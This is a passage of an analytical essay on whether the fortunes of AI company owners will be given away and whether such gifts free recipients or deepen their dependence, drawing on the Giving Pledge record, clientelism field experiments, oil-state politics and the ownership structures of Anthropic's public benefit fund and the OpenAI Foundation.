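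It also spares people who save now in order to give later. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to charitable foundations and trusts that commit to spending slowly. American law requires foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 20% a year and spent 5% would still grow by about 14%. Patient charities like this could become very rich, which would help their eventual beneficiaries but not people who are hungry in the meantime.

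Trammell and Patel suggest extending the spending rule to individuals, so that nobody could outgrow the rest by saving everything. This would slow the growth of savers' wealth, but it wouldn't make them give, because they could satisfy the rule by buying yachts.

### Second thoughts and heirs

Warren Buffett, who has given away more money than almost anyone, shows how a donor's plans can change. In 2006 he set aside $36 billion in shares, 83% of his wealth, mostly for the Gates Foundation, which would receive 5% of the remaining shares each year. In 2024 he announced that these gifts would stop when he died and that his children would distribute the rest of his estate. *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation* (Lake, 2026) reported in June that he was ending the gifts while he was still alive and distancing himself from Bill Gates amid the Epstein investigation.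 By then the foundation had received $48 billion. Buffett is now sending the money to foundations that his family runs, according to *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Warren Buffett hasn't become less generous. He intends to give away about $140 billion by 2034, or at least $17 billion a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett Races to Give Away $140B Fortune by 2034* (2026). The change might turn out to increase total welfare. But people who rely on a particular charity need its donors to keep giving, and a donor can lose interest for reasons unrelated to the people the charity helps.

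Ideas about what rich people ought to do can also change. Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started the Giving Pledge in 2010 to persuade billionaires to promise at least half their wealth to charity. Lichtenberg reports in *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'* (2026) that the investor Peter Thiel has called it an "Epstein-adjacent fake boomer club". Elon Musk signed the pledge, but in September 2026 he agreed with another technology founder that philanthropy does more harm than good, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Are Everything That Is Wrong With Humanity'* (2026).

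Heirs may or may not continue their parents' giving. Fore (2026) says in *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates' Giving Pledge* that many heirs are pressing their parents to give faster, though Fore leads the Giving Pledge's work and is not a neutral witness. But recipients need a long run of generous heirs. If each heir has a 90% chance of continuing the payments, the chance that ten in a row will do so is about 35%.

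AI could make promises more durable. Trammell and Patel note that families already use trusts to stop descendants from spending a fortune quickly, and that AI agents may be much better than people at committing to a policy. An owner could use the same tools to bind himself and his heirs to keep giving.

### The record of the Giving Pledge

The Giving Pledge is voluntary and its organisers don't track who has given what. The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth is also voluntary and revocable, according to the company filing quoted in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, is the fullest attempt to check on the Giving Pledge's signatories. It calls the Giving Pledge "unfulfilled,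 unfulfillable, and not our ticket to a fairer, better future."

Each couple or family counts as one signatory. Of the 57 Americans who signed in 2010, 32 were alive and still billionaires in 2025, with a combined $908 billion. Their wealth had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. Only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, including some who signed after 2010, eight had given away at least half, in life or by will. One of them, Chuck Feeney, gave away his entire $8 billion fortune before he died. On average, these 22 had given away 43%.

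Collins and colleagues calculate fulfilment as

$$\frac{\text{total given}}{\text{total given} + \text{current wealth}}$$

The Arnolds had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, which comes to 62%. The 32 billionaires had given an average of 17.8%.

That figure is less damning than it looks, because the formula values a gift when it was made but values what the donor kept at today's prices. Suppose a signatory gave away exactly half his fortune in 2010 and the other half grew by 283%. The formula would put him at 21%. He doesn't seem to have broken his word, though he does still owe more, because the pledge also covers later gains.

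The 17.8% may be too low for other reasons. The average leaves out seven of the original signatories who were no longer billionaires, largely because they had given so much away. Some donors give anonymously, or through companies and funds that don't have to publish their gifts. The pledge also allows people to give at death, so it is too early to say that a living signatory has failed to keep it.

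Signatories who have died are a fairer test than living ones, and fewer than half of them fulfilled the pledge, though some of their estates were still unsettled. Unfortunately, Collins and colleagues are a bit careless with the numbers. They count 22 dead signatories, but the eight who fulfilled the pledge and the 13 who didn't add up to 21. They also put the combined fortune of the 14 dead signatories from 2010 at $59 billion, but that of all 22 at only $43.4 billion.

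They also object that about 80% of the estimated $206 billion given by the original signatories went to private foundations, usually controlled by the donor or the donor's family. The living signatories' foundations still held $120 billion in 2023, although they were paying out a median of 9.2% a year, well above the legal minimum. The donors can't take this money back, so it is a more dependable source of charity than a promise, but they still decide who gets it.

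A spokeswoman for the pledge responded to these findings in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025), saying it had created new norms of generosity and mobilised billions. It is hard to know how much of this giving the pledge caused. George Soros never signed but has given away 76% of his fortune, while Buffett, who helped to found the pledge, has given 30%, according to *Forbes* estimates quoted by Fortune (2026). The norm also doesn't seem to have spread among American billionaires, since about 14% of them had signed in 2010 and about 13% in 2025.

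Chuck Collins, who gave away his own inheritance, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the growth of these fortunes is "not the fault of the billionaires". Growth of 283% in 15 years is about 9.4% a year, after subtracting whatever the signatories gave. To stop getting richer, they would have had to give away roughly another 9% of their wealth every year. If AI capital earns much more than that, a donor who wants to give away half of his fortune will have to give faster.

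### Does security make powerful people kinder?

The discussion so far has assumed that all the owners mean well. A harsher reply to the moon argument is that powerful people have other urges too, and some enjoy dominating others. If an owner has a little benevolence and a little desire to dominate, a vast increase in his power gives him more scope to act on both. Some people might live under kind owners and others under cruel ones.

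Seth Herd disagrees in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (August 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He argues that most people wish others more good than harm, and that their character depends heavily on their circumstances. He thinks power has corrupted people in the past because they had to compete for it and could lose it. A king who fell might see his family tortured to death. In Herd's view, someone with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear and could help everyone while giving up almost nothing. He thinks such a person would probably become kinder over centuries.

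He reads the history of oppression as mostly a history of greed, fear and bad information. Russian nobles exploited their serfs for money, and some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin. A Soviet official who had promised to triple meat production slaughtered so many animals that he crippled it. Abundance would remove the first motive, and honest AI advice would prevent the second kind of mistake. (Herd admits that he learned about serfdom by asking AI models.)

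He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99% if one person gains secure control. That leaves up to a 10% chance of something much worse, and he acknowledges that malevolent people are over-represented in positions of power. He compares this future with one in which many people each control an AI that could build terrible weapons, but he would rather nobody built such systems until we understand them better.

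Herd was answering an essay by his opponent in a written debate, who thinks that how rulers treat people depends mainly on how much power they have over them. Leopold II of Belgium treated the Belgians well while being monstrous to the Congolese, so his temperament alone can't explain his behaviour. The early United States took Native Americans' land even though it didn't need their labour, so an AI-assisted ruler who didn't need anyone's labour could still harm people. A well-meaning ruler might also impose his religion on everyone, and would probably choose an AI that agreed with him. If there were several rulers, those who spent least on their subjects would tend to win, which extends the earlier argument about savers and givers to military competition.

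A commenter summed up Herd's position as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter argued that most people are tempted to take what they want from others, and that good people are those who resist. If tyrants tortured people for a small profit, the commenter added, their motive isn't reassuring. Herd replied that someone whose AI could outproduce everybody else would no longer be motivated by profit.

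That seems right about goods that machines can make. It is less convincing about status, because AI can't put everyone above everyone else. An owner who enjoys deference needs other people to defer to him, however much he owns. Herd allows for some of this, and jokes that we might have to celebrate the ruler's festival every year. He also points out, correctly, that powerful people are usually kind to their pets, but they also decide when their pets eat and whether they breed.

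Even if Herd is right, his argument is little reassurance about the near future, because it applies to someone whose power is absolute and permanent. AI owners today face competitors, investors, governments and lawsuits, and Herd thinks that competition for power makes people worse.

### What experiments show

Some of the best-known evidence that power and wealth make people less generous has not held up. In 2010 Piff and colleagues reported that people of lower social class gave away more in laboratory games, and two years later that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off pedestrians. But in 2015 Korndörfer and colleagues found in large surveys from several countries that people of higher class were more likely to donate and gave a larger share of their income. Stamos and colleagues repeated Piff's main giving experiment twice, with plans registered in advance, and in 2020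 reported no difference in giving between classes.

Surveys rely on what people say about themselves, so James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop ran a field experiment in the Netherlands, deliberately delivering letters to the wrong homes to see who would return them. They reported in 2021 that rich households returned substantially more of the letters than poor ones. Returning a letter is a small favour, and it may be easier for people with fewer worries, but this fits Herd's idea that comfortable people behave better.

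The evidence on power is also mixed. An influential claim was that feeling powerful makes people worse at seeing other people's points of view. In 2016, the Many Labs 3 project repeated one of the experiments behind this claim at about 20 universities and found no clear effect. These experiments mostly asked students to remember a time when they had power, which is a poor substitute for having it.

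In 2015 experiments by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, leaders controlled real money and could pay themselves more by reducing the group's total earnings. They did this more often when they had more followers and more options to choose from. People who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time. This counts against Herd, although the leaders were in charge only briefly and still had something to gain by taking the money.

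Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy published probably the closest experiment to an AI owner's situation in 2015. They asked Dutch millionaires to divide €100 with a person on a low income. The millionaires gave away most of it, and they gave more when the other person had no say than when he could reject the offer. That is encouraging for people who might have no say. But €100 is at most 0.01% of a millionaire's wealth, and early in the transition owners might have to give up a far larger share.

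## Do transfers loosen dependence or deepen it?

Even if AI owners turn out to be as generous as the Dutch millionaires, and stay that way, their gifts could either increase or reduce their power. A woman who needs next year's payment has a reason to please whoever sends it, but if she has invested this year's payment in something that supports her, she can risk displeasing them. Most of the field evidence comes from poor countries, where politicians and landlords often give people private help in exchange for political support, an arrangement political scientists call clientelism.

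### Assets that nobody can take back

North-east Brazil has frequent droughts, and many rural households there have no piped water. People who need help often turn to a local politician. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) found that 21% of the people surveyed had asked a candidate for a private benefit in the 2012 election year. A third of the requests concerned health care and a quarter concerned water, and politicians granted about half. Because the ballot is secret, people show loyalty publicly, such as by hanging a candidate's banner on the house or wearing his sticker. Nearly half did so, and these displays were more common where the drought was worse.

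The researchers worked with a Brazilian charity that builds concrete cisterns, which collect rain from the roof and hold up to 16,000 litres. Each costs about $1,000. The study covered 1,308 households in 425 clusters of neighbours. A lottery decided which clusters would get cisterns, and local politicians had no say in it.

In the clusters that lost the lottery, 17.7% of people asked a politician for something private in a given year. Winning cut this share by 3.0 percentage points, or about a sixth. The whole effect came from people who had talked to a local politician at least once a month before the campaign and were therefore likely to be clients. Their requests fell by 10.9 points. Requests for things other than water fell too, so the effect wasn't just that people no longer needed to ask for water.

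These figures understate what a cistern does. By the end of 2012, only 67.5% of the winning households had one, while 20.2% of the losers had got one from somewhere else. Requests in 2012 fell by 2.9 points, so if winning the lottery mattered only because it led to a cistern, having one cut requests by about

$$\frac{2.9}{0.675-0.202} \approx 6.1 \text{ points}$$

Brazilian officials assign each voter to a voting machine and publish each machine's totals. Bobonis and colleagues compared machines in the same polling place that happened to serve different numbers of lottery winners. They estimate that winning made a person 10.1 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election. This estimate is less certain than the one for requests, because a typical machine served about 340 voters, few of whom were in the study, and the researchers had to adjust for effects on relatives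 and neighbours. But the effect remains statistically significant without the adjustments, and another team has since reproduced the results, according to Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues' *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"*.

The cisterns had no measurable effect on wealth, but they made a dry year less frightening, which seems to have been enough to make people less beholden to the mayor. The mayor hadn't paid for the cisterns, so the experiment shows that help from outside can weaken an existing patron. It leaves open whether anyone became more deferential to the charity.

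Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, had been in power since 1986, partly through patronage. In 2008 his government offered grants to groups of young people who wanted to learn a trade such as carpentry or tailoring. It funded 265 of the 535 eligible groups, chosen at random, and didn't monitor how they spent the money. The grants averaged $382 per person, about a year's income. Four years later, the recipients were earning 38% more than the applicants who had missed out.

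Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2018), in *Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?*, report that recipients were no more likely to support the ruling party, and that they campaigned and voted for the opposition slightly more. The researchers had expected gratitude. In the 2017 working paper of the same title, 88% of the unfunded applicants said they had voted for Museveni in 2011, against about 84% of the funded ones. About 7% of the funded applicants had worked to get the opposition elected, compared with 4% of the unfunded. But funding did not clearly change which party people said they would vote for if there were an election tomorrow. Perhaps the money made it safer for people to act on the opinion of Museveni they already had, without changing that opinion.

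That would be what republicans hope for, so it deserves some suspicion. The experiment was not designed mainly to measure political outcomes. Once Blattman and colleagues adjust for the number of political outcomes they tested, the fall in Museveni's vote is no longer statistically significant, and the findings are sensitive to assumptions about the people they couldn't trace. The published paper also lists other possible explanations, including that recipients gave someone else the credit or that belonging to a group changed their politics. It is safer to conclude that the grants did not win the government loyalty than that they made recipients freer.

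### Landlords who insure the poor

Recipients owned both the cistern and the grant for good. Labourers in the Indian state of Maharashtra, by contrast, get help when a landlord decides to give it. In *Clientelism in Indian Villages* (2015), the economists Siwan Anderson, Patrick Francois and Ashok Kotwal found that village elections there were free, votes were counted fairly and turnout was high, yet landowning minorities were blocking policies that would have helped the poor majority.

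The survey covered about 9,000 households in 300 villages. At the time, Maharashtra had a scheme that was supposed to offer paid public work to any rural resident who wanted it. Higher levels of government funded it, and village councils only had to administer it. More than 40% of the households were below the poverty line, yet the scheme was operating in only a fifth of the villages.

In about 60% of the villages, most of the land belonged to Marathas, the caste that has long dominated the state. *One Kind of Democracy* (Anderson, Francois and colleagues, 2015) compares these villages with others that had similar soil and climate. The work scheme was about 8% less common in the Maratha villages. Daily wages were 8% to 10% lower than in villages where a lower-ranking caste held the most land, although labourers worked about as many days. Landowners' profits were higher. Yet people in the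 Maratha villages were more likely to say that they could trust their neighbours and that large landowners wouldn't cheat them. They were also 18 percentage points more likely to have given money or labour to a village project.

Anderson and colleagues think that the landlords provide labourers with insurance in exchange for votes. When a labourer's child falls ill or his daughter marries, a Maratha landlord lends money or gets someone admitted to a government hospital. A farmer and activist told the researchers that Marathas "have daanat (obligation to give)". The landlords use the council to keep out the work scheme, which would have let labourers refuse low wages. The secret ballot gives limited protection, because a village of 400 households is split into five or six small wards.

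An invented example shows why both sides might accept this. A labourer could earn 1,000 a year, but has a one in ten chance of an emergency that costs 650. If every halving of income hurts equally, the risk is as bad for him as losing

$$1000 - 1000^{0.9} \times 350^{0.1} \approx 100$$

every year. His landlord offers to cover any emergency, and pays wages that are 90 lower. The labourer comes out slightly ahead. The landlord pays out 65 in an average year and keeps 25, plus the labourer's vote. If public work became available, the labourer could earn the full 1,000 and would have something to fall back on after an emergency, so the landlord would have to offer better terms. It therefore pays him to be generous in emergencies and to make sure that nobody else is.

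Of the field studies, this one comes closest to describing a benevolent oligarchy. The help is real and people are grateful for it, but they need it partly because the people who provide it have blocked the alternative. A ranking based only on trust and goodwill would place these villages above the freer ones.

The evidence is weaker than in Brazil, because nobody assigned land to castes at random and the researchers inferred the trade of votes for insurance without observing it. They did check some rival explanations. For example, Maratha villages didn't have more public goods or more money from the state, so it is hard to argue that voters chose Maratha leaders because they governed better. An AI owner who employed nobody would have no interest in keeping wages down, but he would still want to keep taxes down, and voters who love him for his gifts might help him defeat the tax that would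 have replaced those gifts.

### When recipients reward the giver

Gratitude isn't always a symptom of dependence. After a severe economic crisis in the early 2000s, Uruguay's government began paying cash to poor households. It gave each applicant a poverty score and paid those on one side of a cut-off. Families just on either side were nearly identical, so any later difference between them probably came from the money. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, used this to show that receiving the payments made households 11 to 13 points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. The sample was 2,232 families, according to Ribeiro's 2020 summary, *How do transfer policies affect support for the Government?*

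The effect persisted after the payments stopped, when the government could no longer threaten to withdraw them. Recipients may have hoped for another programme, but Manacorda and colleagues think they had reasonably concluded which politicians cared about people like them. Democracy is supposed to work this way, with people voting for governments that have helped them.

Uruguay is more typical than Uganda. Blattman and colleagues cite a 2013 review in which most studies found that transfers raise the incumbent's vote, though the reviewers worried that journals were ignoring studies that found no effect. They also cite a case in which incumbents gained votes after giving people titles to their land, a durable asset. So owning something outright doesn't reliably turn people against whoever gave it to them.

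Votes are therefore a poor measure of domination. Recipients can vote for the giver out of gratitude even if they are free, and those who are dependent can still vote for the opposition in secret. A better measure would be whether recipients could oppose the giver openly and keep what they have.

| Support | Provider | Could the provider take it from one critic? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
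| Cisterns in Brazil | A charity | No | Fewer requests to politicians, and fewer votes for mayors |
| Business grants in Uganda | The national government | No | Slightly more open support for the opposition |
| Cash payments in Uruguay | The national government | Not without breaking its own rules | More support for the government, even after payments ended |
| Emergency help in Maharashtra | Landlords | Yes | More trust, lower wages and less public work |

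The table suggests that the main danger is discretion over individuals, but it can't prove this because the four places differ in so many other ways. In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people in a single district to receive an asset, a monthly payment fixed by a formula, or the same monthly sum through an official who could refuse it. They could then compare how many people in each group put up a banner for the official's party.

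Maharashtra also shows that an entitlement protects people only if they know about it and can claim it without a patron's help. Applicants for a disability pension there need a certificate from a local official or politician, and a landlord with connections can help them get it, which can turn the pension back into a favour. Many villagers had never heard of the work scheme because they learned about government programmes from the council leaders who didn't want it.

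### The intelligence curse

The landlords of Maharashtra at least needed labourers to bring in the harvest. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, whose essay on capital helped to inspire the talk of a permanent underclass, argue in a 2025 series of essays that whole states may stop needing their people. They call both the problem and the series "The Intelligence Curse".

Like Carvalho, they worry about elites who no longer need workers, but they focus on where governments and companies get their money. Most of it now comes, directly or indirectly, from people's work. If it came from AI instead, spending on schools, roads and hospitals would no longer pay for itself. Rulers and companies could then cut that spending just by following their incentives, without being cruel.

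A simple calculation shows the logic. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state 10,000 and raises a child's lifetime earnings by 50,000. With taxes at 30%, the state gets back 15,000, so a ruler who cared only about revenue would build schools. If AI cut the gain in earnings to 20,000, the state would get back 6,000 and the same ruler would close them. In general, schooling that costs *c* and raises earnings by *b* pays for itself at a tax rate *t* only if

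$$t\,b > c$$

Here, the ruler would lose interest once the gain in earnings fell below about 33,000, well before human work became worthless. Drago and Laine want to prevent this by spreading AI that makes ordinary people more productive, reducing the risk of catastrophe in ways that don't require centralised control, and strengthening democratic institutions.

### Oil money with and without elections

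The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. A ruler who can live on oil revenue doesn't need a productive population. After Equatorial Guinea found oil, it became one of the richest countries in Africa per head, but most of its people remained poor and the same president stayed in office.

But the oil monarchies of the Gulf don't fit the prediction of neglect. Their citizens mostly pay no income tax and get free health care and education, and many have comfortable government jobs. When protests spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the emir of Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then about $3,600, and more than a year of free basic food. The king of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and benefits, while his interior ministry banned demonstrations.

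These rulers no longer depended on their citizens' labour but still thought their loyalty worth paying for. So the Gulf is a better example of welfare without control than of the intelligence curse. Kuwait showed the weakness of this arrangement in 2024, when a later emir suspended the elected parliament. The government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. Many benefits depend on citizenship, so the government can take them away from people without repealing the benefits themselves.

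The Gulf also shows that an economy can depend on workers who have little power. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work. The economy would collapse without them, yet they can't vote, and an employer or official can often have them sent home. If workers' bargaining power depends on being able to organise and being hard to replace, many could lose it long before machines can do everything.

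Norway has had similar luck with oil but manages it very differently. All Norwegian adults could vote by 1913, more than half a century before oil companies made their first big discovery there. The state taxes oil profits heavily and puts its oil revenue into a sovereign wealth fund. Governments spend about 3% of the fund a year on average, under a guideline that parliament can change. Norwegians who dislike how the money is spent can vote the government out without losing access to hospitals.

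Researchers dispute whether democracy has to come before the money, though Norway and the Gulf fit that pattern. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil hadn't made them more authoritarian. In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the damage to democracy appears from about 1980, after governments had taken control of the oil from foreign companies and started keeping most of the profits.

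If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters who gets the money first. AI profits go to private companies, so a government would have to tax them, and its revenue could come to depend on a few firms' goodwill. No democracy has yet had to survive on income that its citizens play almost no part in producing, and Norway is a limited precedent because most Norwegians still work and pay tax.

### People whom states already support

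Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already spend huge sums on people whose work they don't need. Public pensions alone take about 8% of national income in the average rich country. If states supported people only to raise revenue, as the school-building argument assumes, they would have stopped paying pensions long ago.

This is good evidence that governments do more than maximise revenue. But pensioners have votes and the sympathy of workers who expect to grow old, and they have usually paid into the system. Franklin Roosevelt funded American pensions from workers' contributions so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". People who reach adulthood after full automation couldn't earn a claim this way, because they would never have wages to contribute.

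People who have been severely disabled since birth are a harder test, because they may never have contributed and most taxpayers know they won't be in the same position. Rich democracies support them too, which suggests that compassion or a sense of justice is part of the reason, but the support is often less generous. Supplemental Security Income, an American programme for poor people who are old or disabled and may never have held a job, paid a single person at most $967 a month in federal benefits in 2025. The average retired worker received about twice as much from Social Security.

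The programme also cuts off most people who have more than $2,000 in savings, a limit Congress hasn't raised since 1989. The cisterns freed people from depending on the mayor by giving them something to fall back on, but this rule stops recipients from building up a similar reserve. It can keep them dependent on next month's cheque even though they have a legal right to it.

Foreigners can't vote in donor countries and have no prospect of joining the group that pays. The main donor governments gave about a third of 1% of national income in foreign aid in 2024, and several of the largest cut it sharply the following year. Other reasons also help explain the gap between aid and pensions, including a sincere belief that governments should look after their own citizens first. Still, generosity seems to shrink quickly when recipients can't punish anyone for withholding it.

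So the reply holds as long as elections work. In an automated democracy, nearly every voter would live on transfers or dividends, and a party that proposed to abolish these payments would lose. Drago and Laine doubt that elections would keep working once the majority had no economic leverage. The example of pensioners doesn't resolve that doubt, because pensioners have always voted alongside a much larger number of people whose work the state needed.

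### From a village to an automated economy

The field studies are small compared with all this, but one mechanism in them doesn't seem to depend on farming or poverty. People who can get through a bad year on their own need favours less. An AI owner's gifts would weaken his hold on people if they could turn the gifts into something that supports them without him.

They would need much more than the Ugandans got. Four years on, the Ugandan recipients were earning about $10.57 a month more than the others, or $127 a year. That is a third of the original grant every year. But they earned it by working longer hours and using new skills, and in a fully automated economy their work would add nothing. They would have only the return on the capital. To replace a whole income from a return of *r* a year, a person needs a grant worth

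$$\frac{1}{r} \text{ years of income}$$

To replace someone's income with investment returns, she would need assets worth 20 years of that income at a 5% return, or five years at 20%. A grant of one year's income, like Uganda's, would replace a twentieth of her income at 5%. Smaller assets could still help someone survive a few months after an owner cut her off, which may be long enough to sue him or find another donor.

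A share in a company would also make them rely on directors and courts, whereas a cistern works as long as it rains or a water truck comes.

The mayors in these studies needed votes, and the landlords needed votes and cheap labour. An AI owner might need neither. He would then have less reason to exploit people, but perhaps also less reason to help them, since the Maharashtra landlords helped people partly because they got something back. If elections still decide how much tax he pays, the recipients' votes may be the only thing they have that he wants.

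Scale is another difficulty. The researchers built an average of 14 cisterns per municipality of about 49,000 people, so the mayors had little reason to react. A programme that made everyone independent at once would threaten the mayors' position. They might compete for votes by improving public services, or they might try to stop the programme, as the landlords stopped the work scheme. The Brazilian charity could avoid such opposition by choosing households without consulting politicians, but a law that gave people a share of AI capital would have to pass a legislature that AI owners are free to lobby.

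## What today's AI fortunes promise, and who can take it back

A few AI owners have begun promising money and shares to the public before any law requires it. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a fund to hold 5% of its shares. Its co-founders had already pledged most of their wealth. A charity controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and owns about a quarter of it. Elon Musk has promised a share in SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, to every child in America.

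On paper these promises are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could improve many lives. Whether they change anyone's power depends on details such as the class of shares and whether their holder is legally a charity.

### The fund that Anthropic owns

Under the terms in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund starts with 5% of the company's shares. The board can add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, but it doesn't have to. The fund might make large donations to charities or send money directly to "specific populations". Anthropic's main example of a problem the fund could address is workers losing their livelihoods to AI.

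Stockholders had to approve the plan, and they seem to have done so. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), stated on 20 November that Anthropic had put 846.84 million shares into the fund. They were worth about $70 billion at $83 each, the price at which Anthropic sold shares to the public that week (Anthropic, 2026). According to the Japanese report, that price is also the baseline for later additions.

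If each step meant a rise of half the baseline, the fund could claim the entire company once its value had grown 25-fold. So each step presumably means another 50% on top of the last one. In that case, the most the fund could hold after the company's value grows *G*-fold is

$$5\% + 2\% \times \left\lfloor \frac{\ln G}{\ln 1.5} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of steps. The table turns this into money by supposing that the fund spends 5% of its value each year and divides it equally among 340 million Americans. Anthropic has proposed nothing so universal, but it gives a sense of scale.

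| Growth in Anthropic's value | Largest possible stake | Yearly payment per American from the original 5% | Yearly payment from the largest stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $10 | $10 |
| 1.5-fold | 7% | $16 | $22 |
| 10-fold | 15% | $103 | $310 |
| 100-fold | 27% | $1,030 | $5,600 |

After 100-fold growth, more than four-fifths of the larger payment would come from 11 additions that the board could have refused. These figures ignore new shares the company issues, which would shrink the fund's percentage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) expects no dividends, so the fund may have to sell shares to raise cash.

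The fund is a limited liability company, or LLC, and Anthropic owns all of it. An American charity must permanently use its assets for charitable purposes. It must also publish a yearly return listing its grants, and a state attorney general can sue it for misusing money. An LLC has none of these obligations. Anthropic says it chose this form to allow "adjustability between different forms of giving".

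An LLC has a real advantage over a charity in that it can give people money without checking whether they need it. Suppose AI puts a town's call centres out of business. A charity that wanted to send money to everyone in the town might first have to check who was in hardship.

But the owner of an LLC can usually rewrite its rules or close it down, unless the owner has signed an agreement that prevents this. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or whom it would support.

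Anthropic has also promised that none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political donations. This removes one way to use a charitable fund for political ends, but it doesn't restrict what the company or its founders do with their other money. The fund's 5% won't give anyone a say in running Anthropic, because Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary. Without that rule, managers could use the company's money to keep themselves in charge.

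### Giving away shares and keeping the votes

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). If the pledge is worth nearly $80 billion, they would keep about $20 billion, or close to $3 billion each on average.

Someone who controls a company by owning most of its shares normally loses control by giving them away, but Anthropic's founders might not. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The share belongs to an LLC whose members are the seven founders, so they could donate every other share they own and still outvote all other shareholders combined.

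The founders' power is limited because the general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Because the board decides whether to enlarge the public benefit fund, the trust could also affect the fund's recipients. Anthropic says it created the trust because AI is advancing faster than the laws and social norms that restrain other companies whose activities can harm outsiders.

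The trustees choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). They serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely, and one of the five positions was vacant at the time of the share sale. The founders helped choose the first trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

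Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. If so, trustees, founders and employees all restrain one another to some extent. Lovett would probably say this makes the founders' power less arbitrary. Pettit would ask what share of control the people affected by the company's decisions have, and they have none unless they work there.

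Buying shares gives outsiders little control. The public's ordinary shares carry votes, but the founders' share alone carries most of the votes for the three board seats, so outside shareholders can't elect any director even if they all agree. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company but have no vote on general matters.

Amazon and Google can have leverage over Anthropic without votes because they supply computing power it needs. Zinner describes contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on suppliers' financing and what happens if it fails to pay its rent, though he adds that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. People who receive money from the fund will have nothing comparable to withhold.

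### A charity that controls the company

OpenAI's arrangement gives more power to a charity. In October 2025 the company turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Stokel-Walker reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business and, under an agreement with California's attorney general, can appoint and remove every director. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of an AI model, even one that meets the company's own safety standards.

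So the Foundation has far more control than a 26% shareholder normally would. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that this control protects the public better than earlier proposals would have, since they would have left the non-profit mainly to give out grants, with little power over the business. Such a plan could have paid for just as many hospitals and laboratories, so judging the Foundation only by its grants would overlook the control it kept.

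Aprill also sees a weakness in the fact that many of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who devised the thought experiment about nobles who would vote for a tax but wouldn't give. Both serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano joined it in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

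The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. The Foundation also received the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. It announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against risks from AI. In December 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 American non-profits, without restrictions on how they spent it. This early round of grants came to about 0.03% of the stake's value.

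Unrestricted grants largely avoid the paternalism that worries Saunders-Hastings, because the non-profits decide what they need. But the non-profits still had to apply, and the Foundation chose among them. The Foundation exists to benefit humanity, yet the public has no part in electing its board. The restructuring therefore moved some power from investors and executives to a small group of directors, but gave none to the people who might receive the money.

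### One share per child

On 19 October, the day after Anthropic announced its fund, The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported that Musk would give one SpaceX share "to every kid in America" in 2027. His promise goes further in one respect, because the recipients would own part of the company themselves.

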